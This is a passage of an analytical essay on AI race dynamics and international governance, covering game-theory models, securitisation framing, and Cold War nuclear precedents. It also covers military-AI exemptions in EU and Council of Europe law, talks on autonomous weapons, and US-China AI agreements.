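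*Racing to the Precipice* finds, surprisingly, that the more the teams know about each other's capabilities, the greater the risk, presumably because a team that knows it is behind also knows that it can win only by gambling. This does not necessarily count against inspection, because the teams in this model cannot make promises, whereas the inspectors in Coe and Vaynman's model check whether a state is keeping one. Information about a rival's progress can encourage gambling in a race and also make an agreement to stop racing possible.

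Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager took up the same question in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, cite it as a study of how changes in what competitors know might lead them to cooperate. So more information need not always be harmful. The 2013 formula gives some support to this idea, since a leader can be careful without much risk of losing the race if it learns that it is far ahead, but not if it learns that its lead is tiny. Safety research can also have mixed effects. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a model by Stafford and colleagues shows that it may raise the overall risk by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner.

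Abraham and colleagues modelled two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country either goes at a normal pace or speeds up by neglecting safety. Developing AGI first is worth A, and developing it second is worth B. If only one country speeds up, the other finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either speeds up, both lose c because of the shared danger.

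A country that speeds up while the other is cautious therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3 (invented numbers again), the gain is 12. With c at 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 20, they are in a coordination game, much like the stag hunt, in which mutual caution and mutual haste are both stable. Caution is then the better choice if the chance that the other side is cautious is above 12/20, or 0.6. If both governments came to think the danger was twice as great, a chance above 0.3 would be enough.

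Players can often escape a prisoner's dilemma if they meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other's cheating later. A race for AGI may not allow this, since in Abraham and colleagues' model the first success ends the game. They find that cooperation is easier when success in any one round is unlikely and careful work brings reasonable benefits in the meantime. They hold the chance of success constant, but if it rose as the technology improved, an agreement would be hardest to keep near the end of the race, when breaking it would also be most dangerous.

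Researchers disagree about which game-theory model describes competition over advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it would also risk a great-power war and loss of control over the AI. But such an advantage also makes winning more valuable, so the argument depends on governments believing that the danger outweighs the value of winning. For this reason, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the winner's advantage as a separate quantity. Without it, losing control of the AI would count as no worse in the model than falling under a rival's domination.

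### What the models leave out

All these models simplify the choice. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* a government either pauses completely or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe, so the model cannot represent a joint programme that covers only some of the work. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same payoffs and the same view of the danger, and acknowledge that real governments may differ on both. If one government thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 20, they are in effect playing different games. Finding out whether leaders can change such beliefs by how they describe a technology requires evidence that a payoff table cannot provide.

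In most of the models, private companies are either missing or follow their government's orders. That was a fair description of DuPont in 1943 but is a poor one of AI companies, which have their own investors and rivals. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) treats firms as the players. In its model, when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm would stop if and only if the others did. Because firms cannot reliably see who has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the others will give up first. Two governments could therefore agree to cooperate while their companies kept racing each other.

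Firms can also influence what their governments want. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the idea of an AI race with China comes from the technology industry, which stands to gain from a competitive policy and knows more about the technology than officials do.

Treating a state as one player also hides its domestic politics, such as the role of Congress in keeping weapons information from Britain after 1946. Vaynman argues in a later book that political change can also help, because the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can open the way to arms control, sometimes with intensive inspection. For a joint programme meant to last twenty years, q has to cover future governments as well as the current one.

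## How security framing changes the prospects for cooperation

Whether two governments cooperate or race depends partly on what each believes about the other and about the danger. Politicians, officials, companies and scientists try to shape those beliefs, sometimes by presenting a technology as a matter of national survival. If this framing makes a government care more about staying ahead of its rival, it can turn the stag hunt in the earlier payoff example into a prisoner's dilemma. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of how such framing gains acceptance, but there is much less evidence about how much it changes what governments do.

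### How an issue becomes a security matter

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their theory, a speaker with some authority declares a threat to the survival of something people value, called the referent object. This is usually the state, but it can be a culture, an economy or humanity. The speaker then asks for measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. Until an audience accepts the claim, the speaker has made only a "securitising move". The audience varies with the measure, so a president who wants a new weapons programme has to persuade a legislature, while one who wants to classify some research may need to persuade only a few officials.

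The theory does not depend on the threat being real. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on AI-race writing, illustrates this with a country whose neighbour builds a coal power station near the border. The pollution kills ten of the country's citizens a year, but nobody expects the country to bomb the power station. If the neighbour fired a missile that killed five, bombing the launch site would seem a possible response. So the number of deaths does not determine what counts as a security matter. The example is a little unfair, though, because firing a missile is deliberate and is evidence of what the neighbour may do next.

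Desecuritisation is the reverse process, in which an issue returns to ordinary politics and people can again weigh it against other goals. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred this, since they regarded securitisation as a failure of normal politics. Civil nuclear power was partly desecuritised in the 1950s, though weapons designs stayed secret. Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology in 1953, Congress allowed civil cooperation the next year, and in 1955 scientists from both blocs compared reactor results in Geneva. This cooperation also contributed to proliferation, as India made the plutonium for its 1974 device in a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

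### Threats, risks and whose survival

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) distinguish the language of threats from the milder language of risks. A threat is urgent, has an identifiable enemy, and justifies exceptional measures. A risk is a set of conditions that might lead to harm, often with nobody to blame, and it justifies precautions and safety margins. Risk language should leave more room for cooperation, because two rivals can both work to make an accident less likely, but neither can help the other defend against the threat it poses.

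Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 10.67% of the coded passages concerned militarisation and 3.34% concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.60% concerned militarisation and 20.32% concerned regulation. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. Two of the twenty-five texts used no security language.

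These counts describe wording and cannot show what it caused. They also suggest that the wording depends on the institution's job, since we would expect a national security commission to write about adversaries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells considered whether the party in power also mattered, but had too few texts to tell.

Speakers also differ over whose survival is at stake. National framing puts the state in danger, usually from another state, while shared-danger framing puts everyone in danger. Each can use the language of threat or of risk, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's texts include examples of all four combinations:

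| | Threat | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The nation | Report of the National Security Commission on AI | Biden's 2023 executive order |
| Humanity | The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war | Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists |

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses a security framing similar to that of the commission's report. *Against Aschenbrenner* counts thirty-one uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Aschenbrenner asks the American government to treat China as the danger. A Chinese reader is unlikely to see that as an invitation to cooperate, even if Aschenbrenner wants America to win because he thinks this is best for everyone.

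### Why the shared danger usually loses

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states do so little about dangers to everyone. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy centred on human survival, and his doctoral dissertation explains why governments rarely adopt one. In the dissertation's abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he points out that no world authority can speak and act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. When national framing prevails in their governments, they fear their rivals more than the shared danger.

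Sears thought three things decide which framing prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups promoting each framing are, and what leaders believe about the threat. All three were unfavourable in 1946. The American monopoly on the bomb was temporary, the officials who ran the programme had reasons to keep it, and neither Truman nor Stalin was convinced. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, describes Truman as only half persuaded that the bomb called for international control and says Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people saw nuclear weapons as a danger to everyone, armies and alliances had come to depend on them.

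Sears's theory plausibly explains the events of 1946, but part of the general link it draws between national framing and failure comes from its definitions. Sears counted a case as a failure when states did not respond strongly enough to protect humanity, and a government that puts national power first will often respond too weakly by that standard. A better test would establish which framing prevailed before anyone knew the outcome.

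The successes are also hard to credit to framing. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, Sears looked at ten issues, and the efforts on the ozone hole and on biological weapons at least partly succeeded. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but substitutes were becoming available and no army depended on those chemicals. The ban on biological weapons is a doubtful success, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed that the United States was cheating too.

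In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) offer another explanation: policymakers come to see global threats as permanent. Threats seen this way rarely seem urgent. This explanation fits nuclear weapons better today than in 1946, when the bomb was less than a year old.

Shared-danger framing can also go too far. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Existential security* whether Sears's idea would safeguard humanity or globalise power. This is a fair question, since a danger to everyone could justify universal surveillance, presumably run by a few powerful states.

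### What changes once AI is a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it could encourage developers to neglect safety and make governments less willing to talk. They distinguished this from the dangers of an actual race and of one side winning it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that the US government's AI Action Plan, published seven years later, begins by declaring that the country is in a race for global dominance.

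Security framing can affect cooperation by changing who has authority. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that growing concern about AI as a security risk brought in the Department of Homeland Security, including its office for countering weapons of mass destruction. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A foreign ministry or science agency looking for partners abroad would have less say in such a programme.

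Private companies can also gain authority, which securitisation theory does not obviously predict. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare AI with nuclear power, where elected officials and regulators helped decide how much risk was acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, suggested limiting deaths from nuclear power to 100 a year per million people. Governments have agreed no such limit for AI, so developers propose their own and cite the race with China as a reason to adopt AI quickly. Khlaaf and Myers West blame talk of existential risk as well as of a race, so they would not expect shared-danger framing to solve the problem. They make a good case that the arguments have changed, but do not prove that armed forces have accepted less safe systems as a result.

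Security framing also increases secrecy. Aschenbrenner worries most about a rival stealing the weights of an advanced model, the numbers that store what it has learned. A laboratory guarding against this will limit what outsiders can see and treat engineers from partner countries as possible leaks. These precautions also make it harder for outside researchers to check whether the model is safe.

Suspicion then affects who may take part. The Wolf Amendment kept NASA out of bilateral projects with China, but most exclusion is less formal. People may be suspected because of their ancestry. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) links AI arms race rhetoric to anti-Chinese racial rhetoric.

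Finally, security framing can make compromise look disloyal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In a 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That May, the House of Representatives voted to ban American states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters argued that without the ban the country would lose to China. A politician who accepts this argument will find it hard to defend a domestic safety rule, and harder to defend a shared one that slows American companies.

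However, the audience does not always accept the security framing. The Senate removed the ten-year ban by 99 votes to 1, so the race argument failed even in a legislature where almost everyone worried about China. Abiri also disputes the argument, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He concludes that giving up safety for such short-lived leads makes no sense. But those figures cover 2024 and early 2025, and an average benchmark gap does not measure how much military advantage a few months' lead would give in a war.

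Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute is a milder case. In February 2025, just after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, the institute became the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that its work would no longer include "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". ORF Middle East, a think tank, interprets this as a shift in focus from unintended harms to outside threats, with Britain examining AI systems in coordination with its allies. But Britain took no emergency measures, and a new name is weak evidence of a new policy. Rivals could also discuss the threats the institute still covers, such as criminal misuse.

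Security framing need not extend to every area of relations between rivals. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, argues that technical cooperation can continue beside strategic rivalry because engineers and traders deal with each other directly and judge each other by experience. His example is trade and energy between the European Union and Russia, which continued through years of political crisis. The example is weaker now that Europe has given up most Russian gas, following the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Still, the United States and China agreed to set up their AI incident channel in September 2026, after officials in Washington had talked about a race for years.

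### Do the messages change minds?

The most direct test is a survey experiment, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different messages and compare their answers. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 through the polling firm YouGov, after registering their analysis in advance. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The other three each read a short news article as well:

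- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official.
- The arms-race article warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. Cooperation could include joint work between American and Chinese laboratories, so the second statement came close to describing a joint programme.

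Only the arms-race article had a detectable effect. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, reports that the article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, while Zhang and Dafoe's summary says that support decreased slightly. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless the figure means about a quarter of a step on the response scale, which would be a small change. None of the articles clearly changed support for cooperation.

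The experiment measured only what a nationalist article adds to race framing, because even the comparison group had just read that an arms race was beginning. Its results therefore do not rule out an effect of nationalist framing. The difference in results between the Musk and Hawking articles is hard to explain, since both warned of catastrophic war. It may come from the people quoted or from chance. Americans' answers to the survey's statements on military investment and cooperation with China were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so most respondents did not treat the two policies as opposites.

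Newer evidence is suggestive at best. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment on 42 people from an online chat group. About half first imagined being president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. All participants then estimated the likelihood of various kinds of US-China cooperation. Imagining the breakthrough may have raised the estimates, but with only about twenty self-selected people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The estimates also don't show whether participants supported cooperation.

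*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a much larger survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military use, although the researchers had expected them to be more hostile. One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous want their own side to have it. If so, warning people about a shared danger could increase support for arming, contrary to what Zhang and Dafoe found. But the survey did not vary what people read, so it cannot show that fear of AI causes support for military AI.

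American opinion now seems receptive to national framing. In *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*, Seth and Quaggin report that more than a third of the American adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) in June 2026 thought China was the leader in global AI development. However, officials matter more than ordinary citizens as an audience because they decide on export controls and security clearances, and none of these studies tested what changes an official's mind.

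### What investigations did to research

Studies of American research security show how cooperation changed after the government acted on its fears. In autumn 2018 the attorney general, Jeff Sessions, launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage. He described "new and evolving threats to our economy" and named universities and research institutions among the targets. The same year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, began investigating scientists who had not reported foreign ties.

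*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) uses publication records from 2010 to 2021 to study the NIH investigations. It compares American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese partners became less productive, so the harm extended beyond the partnership to American science. The comparison makes a general slump in international research an unlikely explanation, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the investigations from that of other US-China disputes at the time, such as the trade war.

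*Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) finds that joint publications between China and the United States also began to decline in 2019, before the pandemic, and fell more than those between China and the European Union. The timing and the contrast with Europe point to a political cause. The study suggests political influence from both the Chinese and American sides, so attributing the whole drop to Washington would be a mistake.

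Fear extended well beyond the people under investigation. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) reports that most Chinese-origin scientists in the United States felt the chilling effect of possible investigation. Some considered leaving, especially junior staff and holders of federal grants. Others considered no longer applying for those grants, especially in engineering and computer science, the fields that a joint AI programme would have to recruit from. Scientists who considered leaving did not necessarily leave, but those who avoid federal grants will probably also avoid a government project with China.

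The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Thorp (2022) argued in *The China Initiative must end* that there was very little evidence of scientists passing on actual trade secrets. However, Thorp has an interest in open research as editor of *Science*, and any theft that the programme deterred would leave no evidence. The government's concern had some basis, since the Justice Department saw a link to China in around 60% of trade-secret theft cases, but the programme seems to have been poorly targeted. The NIH's director later acknowledged "unintended consequences" for Asian and Asian American researchers, as *Pandora's Box* reports.

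The studies show that security measures damaged cooperation. Researchers withdrew because colleagues had lost grants and jobs or faced prosecution, and they would probably have done so whatever the attorney general had called the programme. The evidence that security framing led to those measures is weaker, because it rests on the reasons officials gave at the time, which may not have been their only ones.

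### Szilard, Ellsberg and the races that were not there

Security framing does the most damage when the threat is imaginary. Daniel Ellsberg argued in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that people had twice made the world more dangerous because they believed in arms races that did not exist. Leo Szilard and his colleagues pushed for an American atomic bomb because they thought they were racing Hitler. Ellsberg and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, which advised the air force, worked on nuclear war planning in the late 1950s because they thought the Soviet Union was about to overtake America in long-range missiles.

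The claim is only half right about Szilard. When he helped write Einstein's letter in the summer of 1939, German officials had already met in secret to discuss fission, and German physicists were still level with the Americans in the spring of 1942. So there was a race at first. But Germany decided that year not to build a bomb on an industrial scale, and the Americans spent nearly all the money after that, when they were no longer racing anyone. The letter also had less influence than the legend suggests. The British MAUD report did more to persuade Washington, though fear of Germany motivated much of that work too.

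Ellsberg was too hard on himself, because he joined a race that others had begun. The United States had been building long-range missiles as a top priority since 1955, and he first went to RAND in the summer of 1958, months after a presidential advisory panel had warned of Soviet missile superiority. That superiority did not exist. Officials had forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range missiles by about 1960, but in September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, American intelligence estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers. Ellsberg remembered a lower figure of four missiles, against about forty American ones.

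The usual defence of the atomic scientists, that they could not have known, holds for Szilard in 1939 but is weaker for the end of the war. In 1939 Germany's intentions were secret, and being wrong might have meant a Nazi bomb. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around then, after learning that there was no German bomb to deter, but almost nobody followed him. The project by then had other purposes, including the war with Japan, and people who have spent years on something rarely want to stop just before it succeeds.

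In Ellsberg's case, some people did have better information. American spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding large missile bases, and the army and navy gave much lower estimates than the air force. But few people could see the photographs, and Khrushchev was boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Secrecy therefore helped the mistake persist, because the analysts who most feared a Soviet lead could not check their estimates against the best evidence. The build-up continued even after the mistake was corrected, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s.

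Governments can underestimate rivals as well as overestimate them. In 1949, American intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. Governments should therefore find out whether there is a race before joining it, and keep checking afterwards. For AI, that would mean learning what the other side is building, which is one of the more practical arguments for inspection and regular contact between governments.

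### The case for security language

Defenders of security language can argue that the danger is sometimes real. A government facing an aggressive rival with a decisive weapon would be foolish to play down the danger for the sake of cooperation. Securitisation theory is of little help in judging such cases, because it explains how people come to accept that something is a threat but not whether they should.

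Framing may also be a result of rivalry more than a cause of it. States that already distrust each other will speak of threats, and their cooperation might fail even if they spoke politely. The break in Anglo-American nuclear cooperation after 1945 supports this. No American leader presented Britain as an enemy, yet cooperation stalled even before Congress passed the McMahon Act, because the United States wanted to keep its lead. Rivalry and language probably strengthen each other, and the evidence does not show clearly how much each contributes.

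Security language can also bring money and attention. The European Union began to present its dependence on foreign computer chips as an existential threat, and *Promising Security, Delivering Dependency* (2026) credits this with raising substantial resources through the European Chips Act. The money was not enough, because Europe still had almost no capacity to make the most advanced chips and was short of skilled workers. But the member states acted together, which they might not have done for an ordinary industrial policy.

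Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a state protecting itself may protect others without meaning to. If the United States requires AI companies to stop their models from helping people make biological weapons, everyone is safer. Guarding model weights against Chinese spies also keeps them from criminals. They see national action as a possible first step towards agreement, and point out that states began to dismantle their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the ban of 1972. The general point is sound, although the Soviet programme that followed shows that such a step may be one-sided.

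They conclude that what a speaker identifies as the threat matters more than whose survival the speaker invokes. This seems right. A government that fears accidents, terrorists or losing control of AI can discuss those dangers with a rival that fears them too. If it mainly fears that the rival will overtake it, it has no such basis for talks, because a joint programme would help the rival catch up.

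Even the favourable examples mostly involve states acting separately or with allies. In the European chip programme, partners worked together to avoid depending on outsiders, much as the parties to the Quebec Agreement worked together against Germany. The main exception is the space station, where security concerns favoured a joint programme with a former enemy. The United States brought Russia in partly because it feared what Russian rocket engineers might do if they were left unemployed.

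## Can national security be set aside in governing military AI?

Governments can set national security aside in three ways when they make rules for AI. They can exempt military uses from their AI laws. They can postpone military questions by agreeing on easier matters first and promising to return to weapons later. Or they can subordinate their security interests by accepting a limit that may weaken them, because they think it makes everyone safer. So far governments have mostly exempted military AI or postponed the question. No major military power has accepted a binding international limit written specifically for military AI.

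### What the civil laws leave out

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company. The article also does not affect member states' powers over national security. The EU treaties reserve those powers to the states, so the legislators had limited freedom here.

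The word "exclusively" is hard to apply to dual-use systems, and Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, explains how to treat them. A company that sells one system for both military and civil purposes has to comply with the Act, but an army that uses a civil system for military purposes does not. If a military system is later used for a civil purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 contains two exceptions. Both appear in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), and the European Commission (2025) confirms that they are in the final convention. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they respect human rights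 law and its own democratic institutions. Matters of national defence are excluded entirely. The drafters took the wording of the defence exception from the organisation's founding statute, which excludes defence from all its work.

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model to banks and hospitals, and a defence ministry in an EU country uses it too. The table assumes that the country is also bound by the convention.

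| Use of the model | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| A bank assesses loan applications | Covered | Covered, though each state can choose how to deal with private firms |
| The ministry asks it to suggest targets | Exempt | Outside, as national defence |
| An intelligence service looks for foreign spies | Exempt | The state may leave it out but must respect human rights law |
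| Police borrow the ministry's version to investigate thefts | Covered | Covered |
| The company builds a version for the ministry's weapons only | Exempt | Outside, as national defence |

The company would still have to meet the Act's requirements for its commercial product, and the ministry would get some benefit from that. But the Act would not require anyone to test how well the model chooses targets, where a mistake could do the most harm. The company could also leave civil safeguards out of the version it built for the ministry.

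Both laws depend on the user's intentions, which can change from one request to the next with a general-purpose model. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 was meant to make intentions irrelevant for atomic energy.

The two laws also largely exclude research and development before a system's release. Several governments could therefore develop a model together without either law covering most of the work. Each could then use the model in its own armed forces, since the laws also exempt military use.

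### Rules written for armed forces

One reason Recital 24 gives for the military exemption is that public international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. That law applies to AI. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. However, the texts states have written specifically for military AI are voluntary.

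The United States launched one of them, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to review AI weapons for legality, train their users, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage before other governments endorsed the text. Schive and Banin, in *Why frontier technology governance is essential in an increasingly fragmented world*, count 58 endorsements. The endorsing states held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but this work stopped after the American administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

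The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which bring companies and academics together with governments. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. More than 60 endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, neither the United States nor China signed.

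*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration on the day. The number had reached 40 when RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) appeared later that month, and the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and promised risk assessments, testing and clear chains of command. They also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", so each can decide what to withhold.

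An expert commission had recommended a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of specialists. RSIS points out that the A Coruña text contains none of these.

Support may have fallen because the texts became more demanding. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even if these were not legally binding. But delegates also blamed the tension between the United States and its European allies, and the new American government had turned against international rules of this kind. Three summits are too few to separate these explanations. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. If he is right, another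 voluntary text will not change much, because more trust does not solve a prisoner's dilemma.

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the United Nations General Assembly, which can only make recommendations. In 2024 the Assembly asked for a report on military AI, and in 2025 it called for three days of informal discussion in Geneva. The United States supported the first resolution but voted against the second, warning of a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology and American forces. Also in 2025, Mexico proposed a separate resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. It passed, but every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

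| Text | Who supported it | Who did not | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states, led by the United States | China, Russia | None |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50, including the United States and China | Russia | None |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60, including the United States | China, Russia | None |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 45, including Britain, France and Pakistan | United States, China, Russia | None |
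| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | A majority of the General Assembly | All nuclear-armed states | Recommendation only |

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. The person who switches it on may not know what it will hit, or when. Many military drones do not fit this definition because a human operator chooses their targets, and some weapons that do fit use no AI.

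Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block what all the others want. At the review conference of December 2021, most countries wanted to negotiate binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this. The conference agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022 to consider proposals and possible measures.

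Supporters of a ban then sought votes in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Officials from 96 countries attended the resulting meeting in New York in May 2025. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by 2026.

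He did not get one. Before the next review conference, in November 2026, government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that, according to diplomats, Russian objections to procedure had forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. Negotiators argued over a few words through the last night and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

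The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the experts may recommend what legal form it should take, including a binding protocol. This is a little more than the parties agreed in 2021, because they now have a deadline and a single instrument to draft. But they have postponed resolving their main disagreement, and in 2028 any party will still be able to block a binding text. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, called the result a missed opportunity. It pointed out that 163 states had supported a resolution in October calling for negotiations.

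Those states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. The landmine ban has well over a hundred members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, decided to leave because they thought the Russian threat had grown. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their use by making them disreputable. But it would probably not bind the countries that build the most advanced ones, and members might leave when they felt most threatened.

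Even a treaty that included every major power would be hard to enforce. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on its software. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in an attack. Vaynman and Volpe associate such low distinguishability with failed arms control.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

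The United States and China have made more progress in private talks than in these larger meetings, but they have put little of it in writing. In September 2024 China refused to endorse the Seoul text, mainly because of its language on keeping humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. In November President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

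It is unclear why Xi accepted in November much the same principle that his government had refused in September. He may have preferred a statement that applied equally to the United States over one that sixty other countries had helped write. Three other nuclear powers, Britain, France and the United States, similarly promised human control in 2022 but did not support Mexico's resolution. They seem to object less to the principle than to letting other countries set conditions on their arsenals.

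In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because Trump now prefers "super intelligence", or "SI", to "artificial intelligence". He uses the term for all AI, whereas researchers normally keep "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. American politicians use both meanings. When Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for a ban on artificial superintelligence, as VOA reported, she evidently meant the narrower one. The White House said that China had agreed to the new name, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording and went on writing "artificial intelligence", according to Mint. Any binding agreement would need to define the term more clearly.

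The two governments have not said which incidents they would report, as Berkowitz noted at the time. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely case was an AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. He thought both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both are accidents that neither government wants, but a state would have much less reason to report a fault in a secret military system, because doing so would reveal a vulnerability to its rival.

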